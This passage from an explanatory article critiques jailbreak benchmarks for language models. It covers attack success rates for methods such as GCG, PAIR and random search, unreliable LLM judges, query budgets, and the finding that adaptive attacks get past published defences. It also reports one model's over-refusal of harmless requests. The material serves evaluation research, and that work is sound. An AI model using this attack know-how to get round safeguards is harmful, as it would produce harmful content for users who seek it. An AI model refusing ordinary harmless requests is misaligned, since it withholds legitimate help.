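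Ranking by the average across attack methods has the same fault as it did in DEEPSEC, the earlier image benchmark, because an attacker can try every method and needs only one to work.

Neither benchmark shows clear signs of active upkeep in 2026. In May 2026, SourcePulse's *HarmBench by centerforaisafety*, a profile of the project's code, dated the last change to "1 year ago" and counted no proposed changes in the previous 30 days. Ecosyste.ms' *jailbreakbench* record puts JailbreakBench's last change around mid-2025 and its latest packaged release about a year earlier. Ecosyste.ms last updated that record around August 2025, so there may have been later work. Researchers still use the benchmarks' requests, though, and the 2026 study of judges described below took 100 from HarmBench.

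### No agreed limit on the prompt

On images, the perturbation budget stops an attacker from replacing a cat with a dog, which nobody would call an attack. But a language model that should never give instructions for building a bomb should refuse whatever the prompt looks like, so an attacker has no original input to stay close to. *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason researchers almost always let attackers write any prompt.

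Some rules are still necessary, because a prompt that asks the model to repeat harmful text supplied by the attacker may well succeed without revealing a meaningful weakness. JailbreakBench also bars attackers from changing the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and from writing the beginning of the model's answer.

If attackers can use any text, the worst case is probably close to total failure for most current models, since Rando and colleagues report that most can still produce harmful answers under attack. An attack success rate between 0% and 100% therefore mainly measures how hard the attackers searched.

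### Weak gradients and no fixed attack budget

An attacker can use the gradient to adjust a pixel slightly, but with text must use it to choose among separate words. Rando and colleagues describe the resulting searches as extremely inefficient and close to random. People often write the strongest jailbreaks, using role play or long conversations that an automatic search would be unlikely to find.

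JailbreakBench's first results show how much depends on the attack. The figures are success rates on models without any added defence:

| Attack | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 69% | 0% | 71% | 34% |
| GCG | 80% | 3% | 47% | 4% |
| A popular handwritten template | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Prompt with random search | 89% | 90% | 93% | 78% |

Llama 2 looks far more robust than GPT-4 under PAIR but less robust under the random search. On Llama 2, a search without gradients beat the gradient-based GCG by 87 points. On an image leaderboard, a gap like that would be a warning that the gradient attack had failed.

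Llama 2 had low figures in the first three rows, but it also refused more than 60% of the harmless requests, while Vicuna refused 9%. JailbreakBench flags only models that refuse more than 90% of these requests.

The attacks in the table use very different numbers of queries. GCG made 256,000 queries for each request. The random search averaged two queries on Vicuna and 25 on Llama 2, but Chao and colleagues did not count the queries used to develop its template and starting text. The leaderboard publishes query counts without setting a limit, so a model's score can get worse because somebody used more queries to attack it. Scores on RobustBench can also get worse when somebody submits a stronger attack, but every model there has first faced the same suite of attacks.

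### A judge in place of a label

A test image comes with a correct label, but for a jailbreak somebody has to decide whether the model's answer is harmful. People are too slow to judge thousands of answers, so researchers use another language model as the judge.

Chao and colleagues compared six judges on 300 examples, using the majority vote of three experts as the correct answer. A judge that searched for set phrases agreed with the experts on 56.0% of the examples, HarmBench's judge on 78.3%, and Llama 3 70B on 90.7%. The experts agreed with one another about 95% of the time.

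More recent results are much worse. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four judges on human-labelled answers from four models under five kinds of attack. On a balanced set, where guessing would be right half the time, the judges' average accuracy was between 53% and 57% (the paper gives both figures). Combining the judges didn't solve the problem, because they sometimes agreed on the wrong verdict.

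These figures exaggerate how bad the judges are in ordinary use. The researchers labelled only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed nearly all the obvious refusals. The 90.7% from JailbreakBench comes from a set that includes easier cases. Even so, the hard cases matter for a leaderboard, because a wrongly flagged answer counts as a successful attack. Of the 6,642 flagged answers in the study, people considered only 1,437, or 22%, to be harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers, but its counts are consistent with 22%.)

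Judges can also miss harmful answers. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) found that a classifier built for the task caught 97.4% of harmful answers, and that 83.5% of the answers it flagged were harmful. When three general chat models were the judges, 81% to 94% of the answers they flagged were harmful, but they caught only 6% to 65% of the harmful answers.

Suppose 100 of 200 answers are harmful, so the true success rate is 50%. With Gao's figures, the classifier would report 58%, the chat model that catches the most would report between 35% and 40%, and the one that catches the least would report 3% or 4%. A difference that large could put almost any two models in either order.

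On an image leaderboard, extra attacks can only bring the score closer to the truth. With an imperfect judge, extra attempts can move it further away. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, an attack that collects 1,000 harmless answers has a 63% chance of at least one false success:

$$1-(1-0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.63.$$

The attack Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, and with that many answers the judge is almost certain to flag a harmless one as harmful. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks before the researchers corrected for these errors, and the lowest afterwards. Their correction multiplies the success rate by the share of flagged answers that are really harmful. It ignores harmful answers that the judge missed, so it can make an attack look weaker than it is. The paper's other recommendation,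 to collect several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first, is safer.

### Sampling and small settings

A language model normally picks each word partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal once and a harmful answer the next time. HarmBench and JailbreakBench switch this randomness off and record one answer per prompt. That makes results repeatable, but it can miss harmful answers that real users would find by repeating a prompt. If a prompt gets a harmful answer 5% of the time, someone who tries it 50 times has a 92% chance of getting at least one.

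*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) judges each prompt on several sampled answers, because one is too few. It measures both how far the prompt generally disables the model's safeguards and how harmful the worst answer is. A prompt can do well on one measure and badly on the other, so a leaderboard would have to choose between them.

The small number of requests also adds uncertainty. With JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests, a success rate of 50% has a standard error of five points, more than ten times that of the leading CIFAR-10 score. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, calculate that even with 150 requests, the 95% interval for that rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Some papers they cite tested on only 40 or 50 requests.

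Beyer and colleagues also ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B with small changes to the set-up that a careful researcher might have chosen. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85% depending on the format of the prompt, the filter on allowed characters and the precision of the model's arithmetic. Without a system prompt, it was 47%. In a separate test on Llama 2, mishandling a single space character lowered the success rate by 28%.

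Such choices can make results differ greatly between benchmarks. GCG succeeded on 31.8% of requests to Llama 2 7B in HarmBench and on 3% in JailbreakBench. Chao and colleagues attribute their lower GCG results to harder requests and a stricter judge. The shorter answers may also have contributed. By contrast, more thorough attacks on conventional networks have changed RobustBench scores by a few hundredths of a point.

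Newer benchmarks face the same problem. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) warns that choices other than the attacks can make it hard to tell real differences in robustness from differences in the evaluation.

### Models that change behind an interface

RobustBench's maintainers keep the weights of most entries, so they can attack a model again years later. But many important language models are available only through a company's interface. Rando and colleagues point out that companies update these models without announcing it and may add filters before or after the model. A researcher can't always tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the answer.

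The handwritten template in the table failed on every request to both GPT models. Chao and colleagues think OpenAI, which makes the models, had probably blocked it because it was popular. If so, the zeros show that OpenAI knew about one prompt, but reveal little about how the models respond to a new one.

JailbreakBench partly deals with this by storing every submitted prompt together with the model's answer. Other researchers can reread the answers after a model has disappeared, but they can't attack it again, so its score stays at whatever the attacks of the time achieved. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used only models with public weights, partly for this reason. It adds that sending harmful requests to companies' models often led to suspended accounts.

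### What an imperfect shared test can do

Rando and colleagues conclude that attacks on language models are a harder problem to define, solve and evaluate than attacks on image classifiers. Researchers haven't solved the image problem after a decade, even though it has a precise goal and limit on the attacker. Rando and colleagues fear that another decade of work on a vaguer problem will produce no meaningful progress either. They also describe how a shared test can mislead. If a defence filters answers with a model similar to the one that grades them, it may get a nearly perfect score and still let through every harmful answer that the grader misses.

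A shared test can expose a weak defence even if it doesn't measure robustness accurately. Chao and colleagues tested a filter that rejects prompts made of unlikely text. They reused prompts that had worked on the undefended models instead of designing an attack against the filter. The random-search attack still succeeded on 73% of requests to Llama 2 with the filter, down from 90% without it. The judge that scored the attacks had wrongly flagged 11.6% of harmless answers when it was tested, far too few to explain the 73%. Anyone who doubts the result can read the stored answers in a few hours.

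This reply justifies using a shared test to reject defences, but not to rank those that pass. Another defence in the same comparison, Erase-and-Check, reduced the random search's success rate on Llama 2 to 25%. That figure also comes from reused prompts, so an attack designed for the defence might do much better. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr and colleagues, found that stronger adaptive attacks get past published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that a model reads). Earlier adaptive attacks on image defences had similar results.

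Rando and colleagues propose studying narrower problems that researchers can define exactly. They mention limiting the attacker to a prefix of fixed length or to small changes in a sentence, but note that most researchers have avoided such limits as artificial. A leaderboard could adopt one of these limits and also fix the number of queries.

A leaderboard for language models could also choose harms that a program can verify. HarmBench already does this for its 100 copyright requests, by checking whether the answer contains the protected text. Some tests of prompt injection check whether the model carried out a forbidden action, such as sending an email. Scores on these tasks would be weak evidence of how a model handles requests for bomb instructions or propaganda, but every attack recorded as a success would have actually succeeded, as on RobustBench.
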